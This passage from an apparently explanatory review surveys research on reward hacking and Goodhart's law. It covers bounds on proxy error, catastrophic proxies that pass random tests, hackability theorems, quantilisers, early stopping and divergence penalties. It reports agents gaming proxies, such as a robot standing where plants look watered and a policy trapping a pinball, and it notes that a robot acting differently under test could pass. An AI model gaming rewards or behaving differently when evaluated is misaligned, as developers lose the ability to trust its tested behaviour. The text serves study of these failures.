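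The proxy must be independent of the environment once the true reward is known, so it can't contain extra information about what will be possible. A designer who knew that 900 of the 1,000 questions would never come up would need only a tenth of the answer key. Real designers know a good deal about which futures are possible, but the model can include that knowledge only if everyone has it from the start, not if it reaches the agent through the proxy.

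The least realistic assumption is that one outcome's reward reveals nothing about another's. Reward models regularly help with prompts that no rater has seen, which would be impossible if that assumption were true. The researchers therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same reward. The formula is the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cluster. They argue that clustering needn't help, because the outcomes in a cluster may be all attainable or all unattainable.

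Suppose instead that each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that a cluster contains a million outcomes. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, so 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. Reality is probably somewhere in between, since some kinds of future are unattainable in every version and others are attainable in many. How much true rewards vary between similar outcomes is a separate question.

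### Cheap bits and the cost of pointing

Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte estimate is probably much too high. An outcome here is a record of everything the agent will observe, which might well fill terabytes. But by their own analysis, the relevant quantity is the number of bits needed to identify *a safe* outcome. If one record in 2¹⁰⁰ is safe, this takes 100 bits, however long the records are.

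A commenter in an online discussion of a similar lower bound objected that pretraining makes many of the required bits easy to obtain. Thirty trillion fragments of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, which is more than the network can store. If people's values can be worked out from that text, developers only have to point the model at what it has already learned. The person who proposed the bound replied that a pointer is a short index into a large set of possibilities, which works only if pretraining has already distinguished between them, so the bits are necessary wherever they come from. The commenter agreed, but said that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

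In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer's message includes everything that gives the agent information about the true reward, even text that people wrote for other reasons. Pretraining might therefore supply the information the theorem requires, though it isn't an exception to the theorem. If each outcome in the small example had a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy would need about 2 billion bits, a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁵ bits of pretraining text. A requirement of a million terabytes would be thousands of times more than all that text. Most of the text isn't about values, and nobody has measured how much it reveals about them. The theorem shows that a safe reward needs information, but it doesn't show that the amount is prohibitive for a developer who starts with a language model.

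Directing a system at the right concept still takes work. In the debate over GPT-4, one commenter summarised Barnett's position as a short piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A critic answered that a program that phones a random stranger and asks the same question would be just as short. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas developers can build a language model into the system. That makes the model a much better adviser than the stranger, but developers still have to make the system act on its advice.

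Yudkowsky thinks the concepts worth targeting, such as having little impact and accepting correction, aren't in the training text because people don't have those values. A commenter disagreed because people often write about following instructions and accepting correction.

If a model had learned a million concepts, a developer could single one out with about 20 bits, but those bits would also have to select the right one. One alignment researcher noted that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to single out, including the wrong ones, so the result depends on how easily training finds the intended goal compared with its rivals. One rival is "whatever the raters approve of". This goal fits every label the raters provide, including their mistakes, so collecting more of their labels gives no evidence against it.

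## Whether a smooth true reward would remove the danger

Even if a developer points a system at the right concept, the proxy will still be slightly wrong. Under some conditions, this makes the outcome only slightly worse. It seems reasonable to hope for that when the true reward is smooth, with no sudden drops or narrow peaks, but smoothness isn't the most important condition.

### When a small error stays small

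A proxy is *close everywhere* if it differs from the true reward by at most some small amount ε at every possible outcome. Anyone who maximises such a proxy loses at most 2ε. Let B be the best outcome and P the outcome with the highest proxy score. At worst, the proxy underrates B by ε and overrates P by ε. Since P's score is still at least as high as B's, P can be worse than B by at most 2ε. With u for the true reward and u′ for the proxy,

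u(P) ≥ u′(P) − ε ≥ u′(B) − ε ≥ u(B) − 2ε.

Suppose the best outcome is worth 100 and the proxy is never wrong by more than 1. The proxy might give both that outcome and one worth 98 a score of 99, so an optimiser could pick the worse one. It would never pick an outcome worth 97, because that outcome would score at most 98 and the best one would score at least 99.

This proof does not require the true reward to be smooth. It holds however many parts human values have and however powerful the optimiser is. Wentworth repeated the bound in 2024 in a reply to Carlsmith's essay on value fragility, and concluded that Goodhart problems are "about generalization, not approximation". He argued that in real cases the proxy approximates the goal well in some region but not at all outside it, as in extremal Goodhart.

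A proxy only has to be accurate about the outcomes that the optimiser can bring about. If a chatbot is choosing between four drafts, its reward model only needs to be accurate about those four. A more capable system can bring about a wider range of outcomes, so its proxy has to be accurate about more of them. Whether developers can improve their proxies as fast as that range grows is an empirical question.

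For an agent that acts many times, small errors add up. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) prove in *Value Alignment Verification* that if the proxy is wrong by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 at each step, where γ is the discount factor, the agent's return falls short by at most ε in any environment. An error of δ at every step adds up to δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), and by the argument about B and P, the shortfall is at most twice that.

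With γ at 0.99, keeping the loss to 1 requires every step's reward to be right to within 0.005. This sounds far stricter than the 2ε bound, but it isn't. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return can be as high as 100, so a loss of 1 is only 1% of the range. The permitted error is half of 1% of the range for a single step, which is the same ratio as before. (Both rewards have to be on the same scale for any of this to make sense, since doubling a reward changes no decisions but can make two rewards look very different.)

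### Rounded peaks

Small errors do even less damage if the true reward has a rounded peak. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short outline of research questions, argues informally that if a convex function over ordinary space represents how bad each outcome is, a small change in its parameters moves the best outcome only slightly.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose the true reward is concave, and that its slope along any straight line falls by at least m for each unit of distance. Suppose also that the proxy's slope is wrong by at most e. At the proxy's peak, if this isn't at the edge of what is possible, the proxy's slope is zero, so the true reward's slope there is at most e. Now walk from that point straight to the true peak. The slope starts at e or less and falls by at least m per unit, so it reaches zero within a distance of e/m. The height gained on the walk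 is at most the area of a triangle with base e/m and height e, which is

e²/(2m).

The triangle illustrates a standard inequality for strongly convex functions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses this inequality in its proofs.

For example, let the true reward be 100 − x² and the proxy 100 − x² + 0.4x, so m is 2 and e is 0.4. The proxy peaks at x = 0.2, where the true reward is 99.96. Halving the error in the slope would cut the loss from 0.04 to 0.01. Halving the weight on beauty did little harm for a similar reason, although the curvature there was in the frontier.

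These conditions are hard to meet. Concavity fails wherever a compromise is worse than the average of the two extremes. For example, a country can do well if everyone drives on the left or if everyone drives on the right, but not if half the drivers do each. A proxy that omits a feature also fails the requirement that the error in its slope be small, because it captures none of the true reward's slope in that feature's direction.

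A small error in writing down a reward can also produce a large error in the reward itself. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a specification changes about one bit and leads to the worst possible outcome. Both bounds concern the distance between the two functions, and a one-character mistake can make that distance as large as possible.

### What a test can promise

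Developers usually can't check every outcome, so they test a sample. This can show that a proxy is *close on average*, meaning near the true reward on most outcomes from some test distribution. A tester who checks 3,000 random outcomes and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the proxy is wrong about fewer than one outcome in 1,000. But the test doesn't show where the remaining errors are, and an optimiser picks whichever outcomes the proxy scores highest.

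Brown and colleagues describe a test that does establish that a robot's reward is close to the true reward in every state. Their imagined tester knows the true reward, can build any environment, and can ask the robot what it would do in every state. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, one state's true reward is 0.7 and the tolerance is 0.05. In one environment, the robot can stay in that state forever or take a gamble with a 65% chance of the best state and a 35% chance of the worst. In a second environment, the gamble has a 75% chance of the best state and a 25% chance of the worst. A robot that stays in the first environment and gambles in the second must value the state between 0.65 and 0.75.

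Two environments are enough for any number of states. But the robot has to give an answer for each state, and the tester has to know the right answer, which developers don't. The test also assumes that the robot's choices reflect its real reward, so a robot that behaved differently when tested could pass.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, which also contains the results on tradeoff proxies, shows that a proxy can be close to the true value on average and still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues consider a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0 for the worst imaginable and 1 for the best. A proxy passes their test if it gives exactly the right value to all but a fraction q of the states. If no state has a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass even when q allows only one mistake.

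In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach. Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three states out of four, but an agent that maximises it crashes the trains. Twenty switches would have about a million possible settings. A proxy could be right about 99.9999% of them and still score a crash highest.

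The result is less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. No score can be above 1, so a proxy that ranks the crash above every other state must also underrate every perfect state. If a tenth of all states are perfect, and people's values distinguish at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about more than a tenth of the states. A test that allows errors in only 5% of states would reject it.

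This relief comes partly from the definition of a catastrophe, which requires every method of optimising the proxy to end in the worst state. A proxy's only mistake might be to give the crash a score of 1, the same as every perfect state. An optimiser might then equally well choose the crash or a perfect state, so the proxy isn't catastrophic by this definition.

### A spike in the proxy

The railway example has a finite list of states, so it leaves open whether a smooth reward would help. Cross and colleagues also study a continuous world, in which each state is a point in an n-dimensional cube. A state could represent, for example, the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. The true value and the proxy are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. A proxy passes if, for a randomly drawn state, the probability that it differs from the true value by more than a tolerance a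 is less than q.

They prove that some catastrophic proxy passes whatever the true value function is and however small a and q are. One such proxy is a copy of the true function with a thin spike added at the worst state, rising to 1. The rest of the copy is lowered very slightly, within the tolerance, so that the tip of the spike is the proxy's only maximum. A second thin spike, pointing down, makes the proxy reach 0 somewhere, as the model requires. The thinner the spikes, the smaller the chance that a random test hits one, so no test of this kind is strict enough.

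This proxy is continuous but has an extremely steep spike. Because the spike is in the proxy, the theorem covers every true value function in the model, including the smoothest. A smooth true reward therefore doesn't remove the danger by itself.

Checking the worst state directly also gives only limited protection. If there is only one worst state and the test always includes it, no proxy that passes can peak exactly there, so total catastrophe is impossible. But the proxy can still peak right next to it, at a state that is worth almost nothing.

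As with tradeoff proxies, this proves only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues call the proxy in their proof "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

Sharp peaks do occur in trained systems, however. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking in language models often exploits them. In one of their experiments, a small model learned to solve school maths problems with another language model as its judge. True reward collapsed as the gradient grew much larger, meaning that the judge's average score had become much more sensitive to small changes in the model. This is evidence that an optimiser can find steep places in a real proxy, though a fall in a school maths score is far less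 severe than the worst state of the world.

### What a limit on steepness adds

Thin spikes are steep, so a limit on steepness should make them easier to find. Cross and colleagues don't calculate how much easier, but the calculation below extends their model to do so.

Suppose the true value and the proxy are both Lipschitz with constant L, where the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Suppose the tester picks states uniformly at random. If the proxy is catastrophic, there is a state z with a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0. At distance r from z, the proxy score is at least 1 − Lr and the true value is at most Lr. So they differ by at least 1 − 2Lr, which is more than the tolerance a whenever r is less than (1 − a)/(2L).

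So z lies in a whole block of states that the proxy gets wrong. The block is smallest if z is in a corner of the cube, and even there it takes up a fraction ((1 − a)/(2L))ⁿ of all states. A test rules out total catastrophe if the disagreement rate it permits, q, is no larger than that fraction.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and L is 5, so value can go from its lowest to its highest within a fifth of the cube's width. The last column gives the number of random tests a tester would need to run without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is low enough.

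| Dimensions | Permitted disagreement rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 4,100 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 86 billion |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | about 10¹⁰⁵ |

The limit on steepness makes an otherwise impossible task feasible in an afternoon in one dimension, but a hundred dimensions would require far more tests than there are atoms in the observable universe. Passing the tests would also rule out only the very worst result. Ruling out every proxy whose maximum leads to a state worth 0.5 or less would require a permitted rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ in ten dimensions.

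Complexity makes a dangerous error in a proxy much harder to rule out, though it doesn't make human values fragile. If only three independent things mattered to people, and the proxy depended on nothing else, a few thousand tests would be enough. If human values have many parts, n is large and random tests can't cover the space.

This is a worst case, and real errors may not be so well hidden. Testers can also search for states with high proxy scores, as an optimiser would, and inspect those instead of picking states at random. A limit on steepness makes this search easier too, because a peak with a wider base is easier to find. But the search is useful only if people can recognise a bad state when they see one.

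The calculation also requires a limit on the proxy's steepness, which a smooth true reward doesn't supply. But a developer can use the true reward's smoothness to detect some of the proxy's errors. If the true reward has a Lipschitz constant of L, and the proxy's scores for two answers a distance d apart differ by more than L × d, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. The developer can know this without knowing the true reward of either answer. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the worse the reward model must be at predicting people's preferences between the policy's answers. Their argument requires a measure of the distance between two answers, which they acknowledge is difficult to define for language models.

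### Smooth in which coordinates?

Whether a reward is smooth depends on how distance is measured, as it did with drug doses. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has watched someone pack a paintbrush for an art class and must decide what else to pack. If the robot measures similarity by words, a toothbrush is close to a paintbrush and modelling clay is far away. If it measures by appearance, a broomstick is close. For someone packing art supplies, the clay is much closer than either. A reward that was smooth in the distance between words would give the toothbrush nearly as much as the paintbrush.

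Amin and colleagues' robot uses a language model to guess the purpose of what it has watched, and then treats objects as similar if they serve that purpose. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this predicted people's preferences better than similarity of words or appearance did. The researchers also prove that if the reward is Lipschitz with constant L in a distance based on the person's purpose, treating a new object like a familiar one causes an error of at most L times the distance between them.

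But that distance depends on the purpose. If the person were setting aside painting supplies instead of art supplies in general, the clay would no longer be close to the paintbrush. The coordinates in which the reward is smooth therefore contain a good deal of information about what the person wants. An engineer can't avoid learning people's values by assuming smooth coordinates, because finding those coordinates is part of learning the values.

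Wentworth and a critic had argued about this in the discussion of Grace's 2019 post. The critic accepted that mathematically simple measures of distance make values look fragile. But he said they would make vision and speech recognition look fragile too, and machine learning handles both by learning a better measure. Wentworth replied that a measure that is excellent for predicting images may still not match the one people use, and he doubted that anyone could tell whether a system had learned the right one. He compared relying on a learned measure to building the world's largest bridge to a traditional design because earlier bridges had stayed up.

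The critic answered that he was predicting what would happen, not what anyone could guarantee, so the two positions are compatible. Learned distances are now good enough for a robot to choose clay over a toothbrush, which gives the critic some support. But the calculation in the previous table needs a value of L that holds between every pair of states, including states unlike any in the training data, and success with 50 household objects can't establish one.

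### A hill on an empty plain

Even with the right coordinates and a small L, a smooth true reward can be 0 almost everywhere. Suppose the best state is at the centre of the cube and has a value of 1. Value falls by 0.05 for every 0.01 of distance from the centre until it reaches 0, and stays there. This function has no sudden drops, and its Lipschitz constant is 5. An error of 0.02 in every coordinate lowers the value only from 1 to 0.9.

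In one dimension, 40% of states are worth something. In ten dimensions, only about one in 10,000 is, and in a hundred, the fraction is about 10⁻⁴⁰. For the same smooth reward, a proxy does little harm if its peak is slightly off the true one, as Grace's comparison with faces suggests, but leaves people with nothing if its peak is among the worthless states, as Yudkowsky feared. Evidence that small errors near the peak are harmless therefore doesn't show that values are robust.

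The proxy can also be wrong without being steep. It might have a second, gentle hill where the true reward is flat and worthless. Ackermann and colleagues say they haven't shown that avoiding steep places would keep training out of such regions. A random test of the whole cube would find a broad false hill more easily than a thin spike, because the hill covers more states. But real tests mostly use familiar situations, so they can miss a hill of any width among unfamiliar ones.

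A second hill in the proxy reward would also explain how harm can be sudden when the true reward has no cliff. An optimiser that can reach only the nearby hill stays there. Once it can reach a higher one further away, its behaviour changes abruptly, and true reward may drop a long way at once. In the traffic simulations, the larger networks had switched to a quite different way of driving, so the abrupt falls are weak evidence of cliffs in the true reward.

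### Straight lines don't prevent hacking

The simplest smooth function of all is a straight line, or in more dimensions a flat, tilted plane. Reinforcement learning has a function like this built in. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a policy by its visit counts, which are the average number of times it takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. Its expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the matching visit count:

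J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where π is the policy, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is the visit count. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts, however jagged the reward itself may be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the possible visit counts form a convex solid with flat faces, so finding the best policy means finding the highest point of a tilted plane over that solid.

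Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. The reason is geometric, since if two planes tilt in different directions, there is always a direction that goes up on one and down on the other.

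The theorem holds for any set of policies that has some volume, meaning that the agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction. It still applies if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

A small difference between the proxy and the true reward is enough to make the proxy hackable, even if the harm is negligible, as in this example. Suppose each visit to A or B is truly worth 1, but the proxy gives 1 for A and 0.99 for B. A policy that gives up one visit to B for an extra 0.995 visits to A gains 0.005 in proxy return and loses 0.005 in true return.

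### When two rewards can't conflict

Hackability is avoidable if the agent can choose from only a finite number of policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and each room is worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen never ranks two plans in the wrong order, though it treats some unequal plans as equal. A proxy that rewards only the attic wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a proxy can leave things out without becoming hackable if together they matter no more than any one of the things it includes.

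The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. One robot might clean only the attic, on 60% of days, while another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy ranks the first robot higher (0.6 against 0.5), although that robot's true value is lower (0.6 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues also stated that for any reward and any finite set of policies with at least two different visit counts, there is another reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the first and can't conflict with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. The visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Two policies show why. Any two rewards that each prefer one of them either agree, in which case they are equivalent, or disagree, in which case they are hackable. (Some infinite sets of policies without volume also allow rewards that can't conflict,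 but others don't.)

A guarantee about two policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy and the true reward never rank the proxy's best policy and a reference policy in opposite orders. If the proxy scores its best policy above the reference, switching from the reference to that policy doesn't reduce true return. The guarantee doesn't rule out a third policy that would be much better.

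Errors about how the world works cause the same trouble as errors about rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers an agent with the right reward but a faulty model of what its actions will do. On large sets of policies, nearly every faulty model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a safe alternative model, because return is linear in the reward but not in the world model.

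Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even if no training process would ever find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns are nearly equal. With that change, the theorem and the 2ε bound are consistent. If the proxy's return is within ε of the true return for every policy, the proxy may misrank many pairs, but only those whose true returns differ by at most 2ε.

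The paper also concludes that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is bound to conflict with human values somewhere if people treat it as a proxy for everything they value. The 2ε bound doesn't help here, because a score for clean plates isn't close to human values across all the things a powerful agent could do. A dishwashing robot is safe mainly because it can do very little else.

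## Remedies that limit how hard the proxy is optimised, 2016 to 2026

Trading shares or running a power grid requires a more capable AI than a robot that can only wash dishes. For such jobs, developers can let a capable system use a flawed proxy but limit how strongly it selects for high scores.

### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed one such limit in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A maximiser would take whichever action it expected to earn the most. Taylor's alternative, a *quantiliser*, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as everything a human trader might do, weighted by how likely the trader is to do it. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction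 q. With q = 1 it imitates the trader, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser limited to actions the trader might take.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The top group has a total base probability of q, so the quantiliser makes each action in it 1/q times as likely as before and drops all the others. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

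Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose the trader's actions cause a disaster one time in 10,000, and a disaster counts as a harm of 1. The base distribution's expected harm is 0.0001, so with q = 0.01 the quantiliser's is at most 0.01, or one disaster in 100 choices. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, because it takes the top-scoring action every time, even if that action is disastrous.

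The bound holds however inaccurate the proxy's scores for the harmful actions are, and nobody has to know which actions those are. Quantilisers therefore work well against thin spikes. In the railway example with twenty switches, if the proxy gave the highest score to one crash among a million settings, a maximiser would choose it. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 and all settings equally likely would choose it at most about once in 10,000 attempts. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one.

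*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that can go to any state and stay there, when a few states display a false reward. Suppose 1% of states are false and 10% of all states display a reward of at least 0.9. An agent that picks at random from that 10% has at most a 10% chance of picking a false one. Even if the false states have a true reward of 0, the agent's true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whereas a maximiser could choose a false state and get 0.

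Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, since it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. Picking the best of 100 candidates therefore has the same bound on harm as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. But the answer it picks ranks on average at the 99.0th percentile, compared with the 99.5th for the quantiliser. Taylor proved that no method gets a higher expected proxy score than quantilising for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become.

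### Unsafe habits and repeated choices

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the trader causes a disaster one time in 50, the bound with q = 0.01 is 2, which is useless because harm can't exceed 1. Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate the base distribution's expected error or decide how much risk to accept. Given both numbers, the smallest acceptable q is the expected error divided by the acceptable risk. But to be 95% confident that a trader's disaster rate was below one in 10,000, someone would need to watch about 30,000 trades without seeing a disaster.

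A base distribution that doesn't reflect human habits may be much worse. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies quantilisers, among other decision rules, using a base distribution in which all available outcomes are equally likely. For a very capable agent, most of those outcomes might be ones no person would have chosen.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Over 1,000 independent choices, the trader in the example has about a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster, while a quantiliser with the highest disaster rate the guarantee permits, one in 100, is almost certain to cause one.

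Harm that depends on a combination of actions is even harder to limit. If an agent makes ten choices with q = 0.1, no single action becomes more than ten times as likely, but a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. For example, a tired engineer might occasionally loosen a safety limit slightly, but an agent could do so every week until the limit no longer protected anyone.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives a practical algorithm for computing the policy. Ranking whole sequences of actions instead of single steps prevents the ten-billion-fold increase, but it can't remove risk that builds up in the base distribution. If a sequence of 1,000 ordinary choices already carries a 10% chance of disaster, picking from the top tenth of such sequences could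 raise that chance to 100%.

### Hidden benefits

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. It holds when the proxy may overrate actions but can't underrate them by more than a known amount. Suppose 1% of a doctor's consultations uncover a serious illness, a hidden benefit of 99, and the rest waste time, a hidden harm of 1. The hidden effects average zero, so the doctor's habits look safe. But if the proxy is consultations per hour, a quantiliser may drop the slow, valuable consultations and keep only the harmful ones. Carey also proved that if hidden benefits and harms can be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

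*When to use quantilization* argues that a fully general autonomous AI is in this position, because its actions could have complex effects far into the future. Quantilisers may suit narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a human is enough and the instructions and demonstrations together contain everything important.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the base distribution. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward, so a maximiser leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. The third task was to drive a car to a finishing line, with distance to the right as the proxy.

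The quantilisers beat the maximisers on true reward in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. These results are good evidence that staying near human behaviour helps, but much weaker evidence that ranking the behaviour by a bad proxy adds anything.

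### Stopping at the right corner

Quantilisers restrict what an agent may choose, whereas *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes limiting how far training goes. It represents policies as points in a solid with flat faces, where the proxy and the true reward each have their own uphill direction. Training starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's uphill direction. If the two directions are less than 90° apart, this also raises the true return.

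When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy most. This may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as training continues.

Suppose the uphill directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most θ. If the training path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it may be as much as φ + θ from the true reward's. True return may be falling once that sum exceeds 90°, so the stopping rule ends training before it does. With θ = 30°, training should stop when a turn would take the path more than 60° from the proxy's direction.

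Developers can detect this without knowing the true reward. They measure how much the proxy return rises per unit of change in the visit counts, and stop optimising when that rate falls below sin θ times its maximum possible value. For θ = 30°, they stop when the rate falls below half the maximum.

If θ is right, true return never falls along the path. The researchers tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side. Without the rule, true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It stops as soon as return would fall under any possible true reward within the angle, even though return would still be rising under most of them.

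That trade-off may be worthwhile if a fall would be disastrous. But the guarantee requires an upper limit on θ. Setting the limit too high loses some reward, but setting it too low may do as much damage as having no rule. The researchers suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Visit counts also take a lot of computation to estimate in a large environment.

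### Staying where the proxy works

Most developers already use a softer restraint, a penalty for moving away from a starting policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set out to explain when such a penalty works. They first had to define a reasonable proxy. Requiring that it never conflict with the true reward rules out almost every proxy, and requiring that it be close to the true reward everywhere rules out many that people use. But without any requirement, even the exact opposite of the true reward would count.

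Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it fits the behaviour they have in mind. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. They therefore call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy achieved. The cars that stopped on the slip road fit this definition, because human drivers rarely stop there and the correlation fails when cars do.

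Their theorem measures departure from the base policy by the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². To calculate it, take the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's for each situation and action, average these ratios over what the new policy does, and subtract 1. With gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Suppose r is 0.6 and χ² is 0.25, so the penalty term is 0.4. If the proxy has gained 0.5, the true reward must have gained at least 0.17. If the proxy has gained only 0.3, the bound is negative and an improvement isn't certain. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will pass this test, but a developer who knows r can avoid deploying one that fails.

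Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare behaviour more common. If the base policy does something one time in a million and the new policy does it 1% of the time, that adds about 100 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.09 to the KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example where a KL divergence of 0.0003 allowed a huge increase in error, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million.

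Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the policies visit each situation as well as which actions they choose there. An agent that controls a patient's insulin might give slightly less than the base policy at every step. Each action would look close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar would drift far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

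The researchers tested penalties in five settings. They swapped the two rewards from the earlier diabetes experiment, so the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin. In the tomato task, a robot was supposed to water plants but could earn proxy reward by standing where all of them appeared watered. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

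| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

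Training with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task. The epidemic proxy omits political cost, and staying near the base policy gives the agent no information about how to reduce it.

These scores also come from the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward, so a developer without that reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The theorem gives a formula for the strength, but using it requires knowing r. Chi-squared penalties did, however, work over a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty on actions.

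### How many drafts to consider

A developer who uses best-of-n selection has a simpler control, the number of candidates. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how to set it. They prove that average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This is weaker than their description of the result, which calls a rise and then a fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods.

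Even this conclusion needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, average true reward is 0.30 with one candidate, 0.33 with two, 0.02 with twenty and 0.63 with a thousand, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Average true reward must then eventually fall as n grows if the very highest-scoring answers are worse than what moderate selection gets on average.

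For example, let an answer's true reward equal its proxy percentile, written as a fraction, except that answers in the top 5% are worth nothing. The average with n candidates is

n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

The expected true value is 0.45 with one candidate and peaks at 0.62 with four. It falls to 0.07 with fifty, because at least one of the fifty is usually in the worthless top group.

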